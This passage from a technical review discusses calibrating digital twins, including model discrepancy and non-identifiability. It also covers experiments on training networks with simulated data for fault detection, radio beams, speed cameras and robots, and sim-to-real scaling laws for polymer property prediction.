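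Parameters are non-identifiable when different values produce the same measurements, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of such data. Here, every pair of k and m with the right ratio k/m fits equally well. In the formula, multiplying J by equal percentage errors in k and m gives zero.

This also matters for randomization. Suppose recordings from healthy machines determine the ratio k/m precisely but leave k and m each uncertain by 10%. The errors in k and m are then strongly correlated, and JΣJᵀ is close to zero for the healthy frequency. If an engineer draws k and m independently, the simulated healthy machines will have frequencies that vary by 7%, and most will be inconsistent with the recordings used for calibration. Drawing k and m jointly keeps the healthy frequency fixed and still covers the uncertainty about the effect of ice.

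Hanging a known weight on the machine and recording the new frequency can separate the parameters, because it gives a second equation for the two unknowns. But with a weight of 10% of m and noise of 0.5 Hz, one recording with the weight and one without determine the mass only to within about 16%. Reducing that to 1.6% would take a hundred recordings of each kind. Many parameters are identifiable in principle but would need more measurements than engineers can make in practice.

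### Missing physics and confident mistakes

When the twin's equations are wrong, calibration can make its parameters wrong too. For example, a spring has mass, and about a third of it effectively moves with the load. If the spring weighs 30% as much as the load, the moving mass is 1.1 times the load's mass. An engineer who weighs the load correctly but leaves the spring's mass out of the equations has to set the stiffness 9% too low to match the healthy frequency.

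The fitted stiffness is wrong even though the fit looks perfect. After 100 healthy readings with 0.5% noise, the usual calculation gives the stiffness a standard deviation of 0.1%, but the true value is about a hundred standard deviations away. More readings would narrow the range around the wrong value. The twin also overstates the effect of ice. When the ice weighs 10% of the load, the frequency drops by 4.7% in the twin but by 4.3% in reality.

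Statisticians have a standard way to describe the problem, which Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) set out in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. They write

measurement = g(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where δ(x), the model discrepancy, is the error that remains under conditions x even with the best parameter values. Since nobody knows δ, they represent it by a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. In its usual form it favours curves that vary smoothly, so that the twin's errors are similar under similar conditions. They then estimate the parameters and the discrepancy together. Ordinary calibration amounts to assuming that δ is zero everywhere.

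Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan examined in 2014 what that assumption does, using a machine even simpler than the spring. It turns effort x into work, and the model holds that work equals βx. The true efficiency β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the real output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives estimates from fitting the straight line to noisy measurements, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

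| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

Increasing the number of measurements over the lower range from 11 to 91 hardly changes the estimate but shrinks its stated standard deviation. The true value is therefore three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91.

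O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. A model fitted to 91 measurements from the early part of the curve predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6, when the true peak was 12.2, and placed the peak more than twice as late as it occurred. Fitting to measurements from a longer period brought the predicted peak to 11.9, close to the true value, but worsened the estimate of the initial heating rate, which was 12.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2 when the true rate was 10. A better overall fit can therefore come with a worse estimate of a particular parameter.

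Disagreement between the two columns of the table is a warning sign. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) notes that a wrong model may give incompatible parameters when fitted to different parts of the data. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences between measurements and the calibrated model follow a smooth pattern instead of looking random. Neither sign is certain to appear. For example, fitting the spring's stiffness with and without the ice would give values only 0.8% apart, less than the uncertainty from a single reading.

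Adding δ to the model of the simple machine made the range of plausible efficiencies much wider, and the range no longer shrank around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed 0.65. This is another case of non-identifiability. For any efficiency, some curve δ makes up the difference between the model and the measurements, so even unlimited data would reveal only the sum of the model's output and δ. Collins and colleagues explain that the initial assumptions about δ can therefore keep influencing the estimated parameters however much data arrive.

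The sum of the calibrated model and δ still predicted the machine's output accurately within the range of efforts that the measurements covered, and its predictions improved with more data. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) also describes the method as unstable for finding parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. Outside the measured range, the data do not constrain δ, so the prediction falls back on the calibrated model and includes its errors.

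Healthy recordings constrain the twin's healthy behaviour, and a correction fitted to them may work well for generating more healthy data. The correction may no longer apply when the twin simulates failures, because a fault takes the machine outside the calibrated range. The disconnector's simulated faults were outside that range by design.

Knowledge about the shape of the missing physics does improve the parameter estimates. For the simple machine, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan specified that friction loss is zero at zero effort and increases with effort. Jaiswal, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties*, did something similar for a simulated ball dropped from a 60-metre tower. They generated one second of measurements with air drag and fitted a model without it. The estimates of gravity and starting speed were wrong, and their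 uncertainty shrank as velocity and acceleration data were added to the height data. They then added a discrepancy term, assuming only that the model was more reliable early in the fall, when the ball is slow and drag is weak. The uncertainty ranges now included the true values, and with the stronger version of the assumption the estimates nearly matched them.

With these better parameters, the drag-free model matched the later measurements less well than before. An engineer who judges a calibration by how closely the curves agree would have chosen the wrong parameters. The better choice for generating twin data depends on how the data will be used. The best-fitting parameters may produce more realistic healthy signals, while the true ones are a sounder starting point for changing the stiffness or friction to imitate a fault.

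Data from similar machines may supply some of the missing knowledge. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fitted a model to ten simulated individuals, with the same kind of physics missing from the model for each. Sharing information about the discrepancy among the individuals reduced the uncertainty in the parameters by 54% or 70% on average, depending on the sharing method. This relies on the machines' models having similar errors.

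Overconfident calibration also undermines randomization. Engineers who draw parameters from the range that calibration gives are using its Σ. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) shows that when calibration ignores missing physics, the uncertainty bands around the model's predictions shrink as data accumulate and fail to cover the model's actual error. The simulated machines would then cluster tightly around a wrong stiffness, and the network would be hardly more robust than one trained at a single stiffness value.

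### When small errors have large effects

The first-order formula is accurate for the spring's frequency, giving a drop of 5% when the exact figure is 5.1%, but it can be very inaccurate for other quantities computed from the same stiffness.

Suppose a motor shakes the machine at exactly 100 Hz, the twin's natural frequency. With light damping (1% of the amount that would stop it oscillating), the twin's vibration is 50 times the deflection that a steady force of the same size would cause. If the real machine is 5% less stiff, its natural frequency is below 100 Hz and its vibration is only about 19 times that deflection. J does not predict this drop, because the response curve is flat at the top of the resonance peak and the first-order change there is zero.

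Interference between waves causes the same problem. A radio receiver may pick up a direct signal and one reflected from a wall. If the wall in the twin is misplaced by a quarter of a wavelength, about 2 cm at 3.5 GHz, a head-on reflection travels half a wavelength too far or too short, and two equally strong signals that should add up will cancel. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* that adjusting the materials in such a twin may not correct errors in its geometry.

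Thresholds in the machine or the detector turn gradual changes into sudden ones. A joint, for example, may stick until the force on it overcomes friction. In the spring example, the frequency changes almost in proportion to the stiffness, but the false-alarm rate does not. Extrapolating the false-alarm rate in a straight line from the point where the twin is exactly right predicts about four false alarms per million readings at a 5% stiffness error, but the actual rate was 47%.

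Errors can also build up over time. A real machine that oscillates 2.5% more slowly than its twin is half a cycle behind after 20 oscillations, which take a fifth of a second at 100 Hz, and the two are then moving in opposite directions. If a network's input is the raw waveform from a fixed starting moment, the difference becomes large, but if the input is only the frequency, it stays at 2.5%. Position errors can grow faster. If a simulated vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² and the true value is 1% less, the two positions are 5 mm apart after one second and half a metre apart after ten. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the simulated path is unrelated to the real one, although its averages may remain accurate.

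In all these cases, running the full twin on many sampled parameter values is safer than relying on J. These runs can reveal a resonance or a sticking joint if the twin's equations include it and the samples are close enough together to include the values where it occurs.

### Wrong signals and wrong labels

In the spring example, the engineer chooses the label, a 10% loss of stiffness, and the twin computes the signal. An error in the twin's parameters makes that signal wrong, although the label is still correct. Unlabelled measurements from the healthy machine can reveal the error, because its frequency is 97.5 Hz and the twin's is 100 Hz.

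Labels are wrong when the rule that assigns them uses the mistaken parameter. Suppose the maintenance staff want an alarm after a 10% loss of stiffness. The engineer simulates machines with a wide range of stiffness and labels a machine faulty if its stiffness is below 90% of the twin's healthy value. If the real healthy stiffness is 5% below the twin's, a machine that has lost only 5.3% of its stiffness already meets this threshold. The simulated frequencies are all correct for their stiffness, so checking the signals would not reveal the error. A network can learn the labels perfectly and still raise the alarm too early. In the general bound for classifiers, an error like this adds to λ.

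The risk is greater when the twin computes the label, such as a component's remaining life. Engineers commonly assume that the fatigue life of welded steel falls with the cube of the stress. A twin that underestimates the stress by 5% will then overstate the life by about 17% in every training example. Ruah and colleagues describe a similar problem in radio networks, where a neural network trained on a twin's signals to aim an antenna may choose the wrong beam.

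Even when every label is correct, simulated data can contain the classes in different proportions from real data, which researchers call label shift. Seven eighths of the simulated disconnector recordings were faults, while a real disconnector is almost always healthy. For the spring, the best threshold is 97.4 Hz if half the readings come from faulty machines, but 97.1 Hz if only one in a thousand does. Engineers can correct for this if they know roughly how common faults are. Forcing the network to treat simulated and real signals alike can make the problem worse. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) found that, in a simulated array of cosmic-ray detectors, a standard method of this type pulled the reconstructed energy spectrum towards the one assumed in the simulation.

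## Experiments that deliberately vary the twin

The spring calculation predicts that a wrong parameter can ruin a detector and that randomizing the parameter has a drawback. Several groups have tested similar predictions by deliberately changing a simulator, retraining the network and comparing the scores. Some tested the network only on more simulated data, while others also tested it on real radio signals, traffic video or robots.

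### The price of spread in a simulated bar

In an early controlled case from 2020, Ritto and Rochinha tried to locate a loss of stiffness in a metal bar that vibrates lengthwise. They approximated the bar by a row of six equal masses joined by springs. A force shakes the free end at about 3800 Hz, and sensors record how far each mass moves. A classifier then has to identify whether the bar is healthy or which one of the first five springs has lost 20% of its stiffness.

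In the training data, the bar's cross-section, elasticity, density and length each varied randomly within 5% of their nominal values. The size of the damage and the shaking frequency also varied by 5%, and measurement noise was added. With 200 training samples for each state, the classifier identified the correct state 93.3% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 81.5% when the parameters varied by 10% instead.

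Halving the damage to 10%, with the spread back at 5%, gave 80.3%. The two figures are close, as the spring arithmetic would suggest, because that arithmetic depends mainly on the size of the fault relative to the spread among healthy machines. Doubling the noise lowered the score less, to 85.3%, and removing the sensor on the first mass lowered it more, to 74.8%. Most of the mistakes in the 20% case came from confusing healthy machines with those that had a damaged third spring. The classifier called 19 of 100 test samples with that damage healthy, and it reported that damage in 10 of 100 healthy samples.

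They also trained classifiers at one shaking frequency and tested them at another. On data from 3600 Hz, a classifier trained at 3800 Hz scored 77.5%, while one trained at 3600 Hz scored 83.0%. On data from 4000 Hz, the classifier trained at 3800 Hz scored 93.5%, which was 3.5 percentage points below the 97.0% scored by one trained at 4000 Hz. It still scored slightly higher there than at 3800 Hz because 4000 Hz is close to a resonance, where damage is easier to detect.

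Ritto and Rochinha argue that varying the frequency during training helps a classifier cope with such shifts, but their evidence is unclear. A classifier trained at exactly 3800 Hz and tested at exactly 3600 Hz scored 80.5%, which they compare with 83.0% "when fluctuations are allowed". However, they also give 83.0% as the score for the classifier trained at 3600 Hz.

The "physical" bar in this study is itself a simulation, with 40 elements instead of six masses, and its three lowest natural frequencies differ from the six-mass model's by 1 to 5%. The classifier fits a multidimensional bell curve to the data from each state and picks the most probable state, so it is not a neural network. More seriously, the accuracy figures come from samples of the six-mass model, which also generated the training data. The drop from 93.3% to 81.5% therefore measures the accuracy lost by using a wide spread.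 We can't tell from it how much an inaccurate twin would reduce accuracy, or whether the wider spread would have helped on balance with a bar that differs from the model.

### A wrong antenna and a few real measurements

Tests on real measurements can answer that kind of question, and one such test comes from radio. A base station with many small antennas can aim a narrow beam at a moving car, but it normally has to try every beam to find the best one, which leaves less time for sending data. Jiang and Alkhateeb (2023), in *Digital Twin Based Beam Prediction*, trained a neural network to choose among 16 beams using only the car's position.

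The real data came from a car with a GPS receiver and a 60 GHz transmitter, which drove along two streets in front of a base station while the station measured the power on every beam. The twin was a 3D model of the site, used to calculate the signal at positions 10 cm apart. The calculation included only the direct path between car and station, because that path dominated the real signals. The model was not updated afterwards, so strictly it is a digital model rather than a digital twin.

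They then varied one part of the twin, the directions of the 16 beams. One version used the directions measured on the real antenna, and the other used an idealized antenna with evenly spaced beams, which many engineers would have accepted as a reasonable default. The main score was top-2 accuracy, the share of real test positions for which the best beam is one of the network's first two choices. The network trained only on the twin with measured beams scored 91.4%, and the one trained with idealized beams scored 84.8%. The idealized beams therefore raised the share of misses from 8.6% to 15.2%.

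The network receives correct positions in both versions. With the wrong directions, however, the labels are wrong because the twin's boundaries between beams are in the wrong places on the street.

After fine-tuning on fewer than 20 real data points, the twin-trained network came close to the best performance that Jiang and Alkhateeb observed. A network trained only on real data needed about 100 points to reach that level (they plot this baseline's accuracy but don't state a figure). With more than 20 real points, the twin's antenna description hardly affected performance.

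The problem was easy for a twin because the direct path dominated and small errors in beam choice lost little power. When Jiang and Alkhateeb skipped the network and copied the best beam from the nearest simulated position, they found the right beam only 56.1% of the time. But the copied beam was never more than two places away from the right one, and on average it delivered 84.8% of the best possible power.

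Errors in the simulated surroundings make a harder test. *Digital Twin Networks for 6G Wireless Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which the simulated site lacked the foliage and had its buildings shifted by 2 metres. A network pretrained on this site and fine-tuned on 30% of the real data reached about 98% of the accuracy of one trained on all of it. The survey warns that larger differences may require more real data. The result may also not carry over to real measurements, because the "real" site was probably a second simulation. According to the survey, the two sites differed only in the foliage and the building positions, whereas a real street would differ from its model in many other ways.

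### A road camera in the wrong place

*Digital twins to alleviate the need for real field data* (Hernández Martínez, García Daza and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger losses in estimating vehicle speed from a roadside camera. Real training data are hard to collect for this task because each clip needs an accurate speed from another sensor. The study used a public collection of 7,958 real clips, with speeds measured by wire loops in the road, and reproduced the scene in CARLA, a driving simulator.

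The collection gives the camera's height but not its exact position and angle. The researchers estimated these by adjusting the virtual camera until the corners of the wire loops appeared in the right places in the image. They attribute the imperfect fit to lens distortion. They also describe varying the camera's downward tilt by a few degrees from clip to clip. The network received 16 frames covering about one second and output a speed.

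They compared this twin with two less faithful simulations. In one, the camera matched the real one, but the vehicles entered the picture earlier than in the real clips. The other, which they had built for previous work, had clips from several camera positions. The table gives the average error in km/h.

| Training data | Clips | Error in simulation | Error on real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 7,958 | – | 0.53 |
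| Twin, large set | 6,022 | 0.74 | 2.66 |
| Twin, small set | 1,800 | 0.84 | 3.03 |
| Right camera, vehicles enter earlier | 6,022 | 0.30 | 13.81 |
| Several camera positions | 3,660 | 0.25 | 26.35 |

The speeds ranged from 10 to 80 km/h. If they were spread evenly over that range, always guessing 45 km/h would give an average error of 17.5 km/h, so the network trained on several camera positions may have been less accurate than a constant guess. Yet it had the lowest error in simulation. The two failed networks had simulation errors less than half those of the networks that worked. Simulation results were similarly misleading for the disconnector.

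Hernández Martínez and colleagues do not isolate why a vehicle's starting position matters so much, but a plausible explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. If every training vehicle starts at the same place, the network can infer the speed from the vehicle's position in the last frame, without comparing frames. Over a 1.03-second clip, an error of 13.8 km/h then corresponds to a starting position that is wrong by about 4 metres, roughly one car length. This shortcut works in simulation but fails when the starting point changes.

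Increasing the data from the same twin from 1,800 clips to 6,022 reduced the error on real video by only 0.37 km/h, while correcting the starting position reduced it by more than 11 km/h. Even with the better twin, the error was five times that of the network trained on real video. Part of the remaining error probably arose because the simulated vehicles drove at constant speed, whereas the real camera stood near a traffic light, where slow vehicles are often speeding up or braking. The error for motorbikes was more than double that for cars. The researchers suspect this is because motorbikes are small in the picture or look less realistic in the simulator.

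The comparison is a weak measure of sensitivity because the changes were large and each was made in a single step. It therefore can't show how precisely a camera has to be calibrated to keep the error acceptable. That would require a series of real tests with the tilt wrong by, for example, half a degree, one degree and two degrees.

### Exact copies against varied ones

The road camera results seem to show that the closest copy makes the best training data. An off-road driving experiment suggests the same, though the advantage was much smaller. In *Digital Twins Meet the Koopman Operator*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2024) scanned a patch of uneven grass with the lidar on a vehicle one fifth the size of a car, then rebuilt the ground in a simulator. Two people drove a simulated copy of the vehicle by remote control, for about 40 minutes on this replica and about 168 minutes on a larger,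 invented terrain with more varied features. The vehicle model was the same on both terrains, so only the ground differed.

The researchers fitted a model to each set of drives to predict the vehicle's movement, and a control program then used that model to follow planned paths. Each was a Koopman model, a set of linear equations in the position and its powers, rather than a neural network. Data from the exact terrain gave 12.1% better tracking on average, with about a quarter of the driving time.

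That figure averages simulated and real runs. For the real runs alone, the same formula gives an improvement of about 8%, with the average error falling from 21.5 cm to 19.9 cm. In simulation, the errors were only 6.2 cm and 5.4 cm. Most of the error on the real grass therefore came from something that copying the terrain did not fix, perhaps the vehicle model, which was common to both. Samak and colleagues give one error for each of four paths, with no measure of scatter, so the 1.6 cm difference could be partly due to chance.

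A robot experiment gave what looks like the opposite result. Dai, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning*, introduced the "digital cousin", a virtual object or scene that resembles a real one in shape and function without copying it. A cousin of a kitchen cabinet, for instance, has a similar arrangement of doors and handles but may differ in its proportions and details. Their software takes a single photograph, finds similar objects in a library of 3D models and arranges them like the objects in the picture. ("Digital twin" in this and the following robot studies means a copy of a scene or an object made once, with no later updates.)

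The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a scripted program that opened simulated doors thousands of times. They then tested the network, which had seen no real training data, on a real robot that had to open the door of an IKEA cabinet.

| Simulated training cabinets | Success in simulation (50 trials) | Success on the real cabinet (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 100% | 25% |
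| Exact twin, with position and size varied more widely | 70% | 55% |
| Cousins only | 94% | 90% |
| Exact twin and cousins | 92% | 95% |

With 20 trials, 90% and 95% differ by one opened door, so adding the exact twin to the cousins had no detectable effect. The gap between 5 successes for the twin and 18 for the cousins is far too large to be chance. Varying the twin's position and size more widely recovered some of the loss, but lowered the success rate in simulation from 100% to 70%. Cousins helped more and reduced success in simulation much less, presumably because they vary in ways that real cabinets do. Stretching one cabinet also produces shapes that nobody would build.

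Dai and colleagues also ran simulated tests, which help explain the real one. For door opening, they trained every network on 10,000 demonstrations, divided among the available cabinets, so using more cabinets did not mean using more data. On the twin's own cabinet, networks trained on the exact twin succeeded 90% of the time on average, and those trained on eight cousins succeeded 93% of the time. On another cabinet that was in neither group's training data, the figures were 68% and 93%.

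So the network trained on the exact twin did not do much worse than those trained on the cousins when the test cabinet was identical to the twin. The drop to 25% came with the move to the real cabinet. Dai and colleagues suggest that the wider training data helped the network tolerate errors in the model of the cabinet and in the robot's depth perception. A real cabinet seen through a real sensor in effect differs slightly from its exact twin, and a network trained on only one shape had never needed to cope with any difference.

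### Near copies and unrelated scenes

The off-road and cabinet experiments appear to disagree about whether a twin should be exact because they compared the exact twin with different alternatives. Samak and colleagues compared it with an invented terrain unrelated to their patch of grass, while Dai and colleagues compared it with cabinets similar to the target. When Dai and colleagues instead trained on every suitable cabinet in the three nearest categories of their library, success on the twin's own cabinet fell to 78%, below the exact twin's 90%. In both studies, the exact twin did better than an unrelated or very broad set of scenes. Nobody tested slightly altered versions of the grass, which might have beaten the exact one.

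A test in a real building supports the first half of this. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), engineers further trained COMPASS, a navigation network from NVIDIA, in a twin of the research centre where their warehouse robots would drive. The original network reached its goal in 65.3% of real trials, averaged over four scenarios. Training in the twin raised this to about 83%, and making the simulated images photorealistic raised it to 91.7%. In the hardest scenario, the network trained without photorealistic images succeeded in 72.0% of simulated trials but 54.8% of real ones. The engineers warn against comparing simulated and real success rates directly, because they could only approximately reproduce the objects' positions and had randomized the simulated scenes more widely.

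Whether near copies of a scene ("cousins") make better training data than an exact copy seems to depend on how much the real scene will differ from the twin. In *PRISM*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two on one robot task, putting a box into a basket, and used the same software to generate both training sets. In the scene they had copied, the robot trained on the twin succeeded in all 10 trials and the one trained on cousins in 8. When they changed the objects and the background, the twin-trained robot's success rate fell to 30%, while the cousin-trained robot's stayed at 80%.

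With only 10 trials in the original scene and 5 in each changed one, two failures out of 10 would not be surprising even for a robot as good as the first. The drop to 30% is harder to attribute to chance. It is also unclear why the exact twin worked so well here in the original scene after failing on Dai and colleagues' cabinet. One possible reason is that Ko and colleagues started from a large network already trained on many real robot recordings, which may have taught it to handle real cameras and small differences in shape. Dai and colleagues' network had learned the task only from simulated demonstrations.

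*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) kept the twin and added cousins to the training data. When the task was to put a pot on a stove, training on varied objects raised real-world success with unseen objects by 50 percentage points. When it was to throw away trash, the gains reached 20 points. Changes in layout were harder to handle. When the task was to put away a marker pen, a network trained only on the original layout never succeeded in rearranged scenes, and one trained on varied layouts succeeded 16% of the time.

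The gain from variety also depends on what varies. *WorldComposer* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 real and 50 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks. Spreading the simulated ones over ten scenes instead of one raised the real-world success rate in unfamiliar scenes from 40% to 62%. Spreading them over ten objects raised the rate with unfamiliar objects only from 38% to 45%. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so neither gain came from more data.

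This suggests varying the things that are uncertain or likely to change, and fixing those that are both known and permanent. A household robot will have to handle new dishes, so simulating many dishes makes sense. The roadside camera is bolted in place and its position can be estimated from marks on the road, so clips from other positions trained the speed network on views it would never receive. Varying the camera's tilt by a few degrees was still worthwhile, because its angle was known only to within about that range.

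## Measured learning curves: how many simulated samples equal one real sample

In the crossover calculation, an error of b² remains even with unlimited twin data, and nobody knows its size in advance. An engineer can estimate a limit like this from a learning curve, provided that the network is fine-tuned on the same real data at every point and tested on real examples. More simulation should help while the curve is still falling, but once it flattens, the engineer needs a better simulator or more real data.

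### A curve with a floor

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, found that such curves mostly follow a simple formula,

error ≈ D·n^(−α) + C,

where n is the number of simulated samples. C is the transfer gap, the error that remains however many simulated samples the engineer adds. The other term is the part that more simulation can remove. D sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks. With α = 0.5, halving this part takes four times as many samples. With α = 0.1, it takes about a thousand times as many.

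They arrived at the formula by looking at how the error depended on both kinds of data. It kept falling towards zero as they added real examples, but levelled off when they added only simulated ones. With m real examples, a formula that behaves this way is

error ≈ (A·n^(−α) + B)·m^(−β).

For a fixed m, this is the first formula with D = A·m^(−β) and C = B·m^(−β). The transfer gap therefore depends on both the simulator and the number of real examples used for fine-tuning, and it shrinks as the engineer adds more of them. Larger networks also had a smaller gap.

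Mikami and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error that has the same form, but under much simpler conditions than those of their experiments. The proof covers a very wide network with a single hidden layer that learns to predict a number from noise-free examples, with a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. It also assumes that simulated and real inputs have the same distribution and only the answers differ, which is seldom true of a digital twin. The error itself may not follow the curve even if its upper limit does, so the evidence for the formula comes mainly from the experiments.

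In those experiments, they pretrained image networks on computer-generated pictures of objects in a room and fine-tuned them on small sets of photographs. The formula fitted most of the curves well between 1,000 and 64,000 pictures, and the trend continued up to 1.28 million. In one experiment they varied the numbers of both generated pictures and photographs. The fitted constants imply that going from 1,000 generated pictures to an unlimited number would lower the error by only about 5%, while doubling the photographs would lower it by 20%.

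The individual constants are less certain than the good fits suggest. Each curve had seven points, and quite different pairs of D and α gave almost the same curve. This is the same non-identifiability problem as in calibration. Mikami and colleagues dealt with it by fixing D at 0.48 everywhere, so their values of α depend on that choice.

They then varied how the pictures were made. More objects per picture, random lighting, and random wall and floor textures all lowered α, so the error fell more slowly, but they also lowered C. (Minami and colleagues, whose materials study comes next, cite this result as an increase in α, but the original paper reports a decrease.) A varied data set can therefore give a higher error than a plain one when both are small and a lower error when both are large, so comparing them at a single size may lead to the wrong choice.

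Adding surface textures to the objects themselves was an exception, because it raised C. Mikami and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to recognize objects by texture instead of shape. However, the two sets also differed in which objects they included, since the untextured set contained only 58 industrial parts out of about 170 objects.

### Seventy thousand simulated polymers

The most detailed curves for physical measurements come from materials science. In *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict the properties of polymers, the long-chain molecules that plastics are made of. Making and measuring a new polymer is slow, so they simulated about 70,000 with molecular dynamics, which uses the forces between atoms to compute how they move. Each simulation contained ten chains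 of roughly 1,000 atoms.

Minami and colleagues pretrained a network to predict one simulated property of a polymer from 190 numbers describing its repeating unit. They used ten amounts of simulated data, from 100 polymers up to the full set. They then fine-tuned the network on a random 80% of the measured polymers, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 500 times for each amount.

| Property | Measured polymers | Known errors in the simulations | Error on measured polymers as n grew |
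|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 607 | Small | Kept falling |
| Refractive index | 234 | Small | Kept falling |
| Heat capacity | 104 | Values much too high, with some random scatter | Fell more slowly after about 10,000 |
| Thermal conductivity | 39 | Slight bias, large random scatter | Levelled off after about 10,000 |

For all four properties, pretraining gave a clearly lower error than training on the measurements alone. The simulated heat capacities are too high because the simulations use classical mechanics, in which every vibration in a molecule takes up its full share of heat. In a real polymer, quantum effects prevent the stiffest bonds from taking up much heat at room temperature. The simulated values scatter because each simulation starts from a random arrangement of chains, and different arrangements of the same polymer give somewhat different results.

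Minami and colleagues suggest that this scatter is one of the main influences on how well a property scales. The table fits that explanation, but the two properties with the worst simulations also have the fewest measurements, which could explain the pattern too. In principle, random scatter averages out over many samples, so it should slow improvement without stopping it. Fine-tuning can also correct a bias that is nearly the same for every polymer.

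A larger study by the same group, *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), at least partly supports the second explanation. It extended the database to 125,658 polymers of this kind. Heat capacity scaled comparatively well despite its bias, but thermal conductivity still levelled off at about 10,000 simulations. The group points out that, with 39 measured values, the measurements limit what the network can achieve.

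The curve for thermal conductivity is also hard to trust because it is based on only 39 polymers, with about eight in each test. Repeating the split 500 times averages out chance differences between splits, but it does not measure how well the network would do on other polymers, because every split draws on the same 39.

### One measurement for 221 simulations

For density, Minami and colleagues varied the number of simulations, n, and the number of measured polymers, m, together. Their 2024 preprint gives the fitted error as

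R = (0.0192 + 0.338·n^(−0.265))·m^(−0.239) + 0.0535.

The constant at the end is an error that neither kind of data removes. (The journal *npj Computational Materials* published the study in May 2025, according to the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *A New Horizon in Data-Driven Materials Research* (2025), and Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, amended it in June.)

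With all the available data, n = 71,068 and m = 601, the formula gives an error of about 0.061. Of this, 0.0535 is the constant and 0.0042 would disappear only with more measurements. The remaining 0.0038 would disappear with unlimited simulations, lowering the error only to about 0.058.

Minami and colleagues compared how much one more sample of each kind would reduce the error. One more measured polymer lowers it by about 3.1 millionths and one more simulated polymer by about 0.014 millionths, so by their estimate one measurement is worth about 221 simulations.

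That rate holds only at that point on the surface. Differentiating the formula for R gives the general expression

exchange rate = (β/α) × (n/m) × (1 + (B/A)·n^α),

with α = 0.265, β = 0.239, A = 0.338 and B = 0.0192. The rate rises a little faster than the number of simulations and falls in proportion to the number of measurements.

| Simulations so far | Measurements so far | Simulations worth one more measurement |
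|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 601 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 601 | 25 |
| 71,068 | 601 | 220 |
| 1,000,000 | 601 | 4,800 |
| 71,068 | 100 | 1,300 |

For someone who has run only 1,000 simulations, one more measurement is therefore worth two more simulations. The last row is closer to a low-data regime, where each additional measurement is worth far more simulations than it was to Minami and colleagues.

The rate also does not hold for large exchanges. By the same formula, matching the benefit of another 601 measurements would take about 234,000 more simulations, or 389 per measurement. With only 100 measured polymers, reaching the present error of 0.061 would take about ten million simulations, and with fewer than 40, no number of simulations would be enough. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data used for the fit, so only their rough size is meaningful.

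221 simulations may or may not be cheaper than one measurement. Building the database of Yoshida and colleagues took about 100 million node-hours (hours on a single processor) on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That is at most about 800 node-hours per polymer, since the total also included other kinds of simulation. At that rate, 221 simulations would take up to about 176,000 node-hours, although a project that needed only the density could use fewer.

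Minami and colleagues found a different rate for another task, predicting how well a polymer mixes with a solvent. They trained the network on 9,129 simulated polymer-solvent pairs and about 600 measured ones at once, and found that one measurement was worth 109 simulations. In this task, additional simulations became more useful as the number of measurements grew, the opposite of what the formula for R implies, so they had to drop the formula and fit a separate curve for each kind of data. The two curves give errors of 0.174 and 0.185 at the point where they should agree, so the figure of 109 is rough.

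The average for this task also hid large differences between types of polymer. As simulations were added, the error fell steeply for polystyrenes and polyethers but hardly at all for polyacrylamides. Predictions improved mostly for the types that the simulations described well, though they also improved a great deal for polystyrenes, which were simulated poorly. Polyacrylamides had only 29 measurements, too few to conclude that simulation cannot help with them.

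### When the fitted gap is zero

For several of these curves, the fitted value of C is practically zero, but this does not establish that enough simulation would remove the error altogether. For density, Minami and colleagues first fitted a curve with the measurements fixed, and from it they expect the error to approach zero as n grows. But their formula for R, fitted to the same property, levels off at 0.058. The measured points lie between 100 and about 70,000 simulations, and in that range a slow decline towards zero can look much like a decline towards a positive limit.

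In another experiment, they used real data for both stages, pretraining a network on the measured thermal conductivity of up to 5,910 inorganic compounds and fine-tuning it to predict electrical conductivity. The fitted C was less than a millionth, yet they report that the average error levelled off at around 4,000 compounds. Predictions kept improving for metals, in which the same electrons carry both heat and charge, but not for materials that depart from this rule.

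Even if C is zero, adding simulations may barely reduce the error when α is small. In the solvent task, α was 0.0348, so ten times as many simulations would lower the error by about 8%, and halving the error would take roughly 450 million times as many. The preprint's exponent for refractive index is smaller still, at 0.0145, so a tenfold increase would lower the error by only 3%. An engineer deciding how many simulations to run should therefore look at the predicted error for a feasible n before looking at C.

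### Curves from 2025 and 2026

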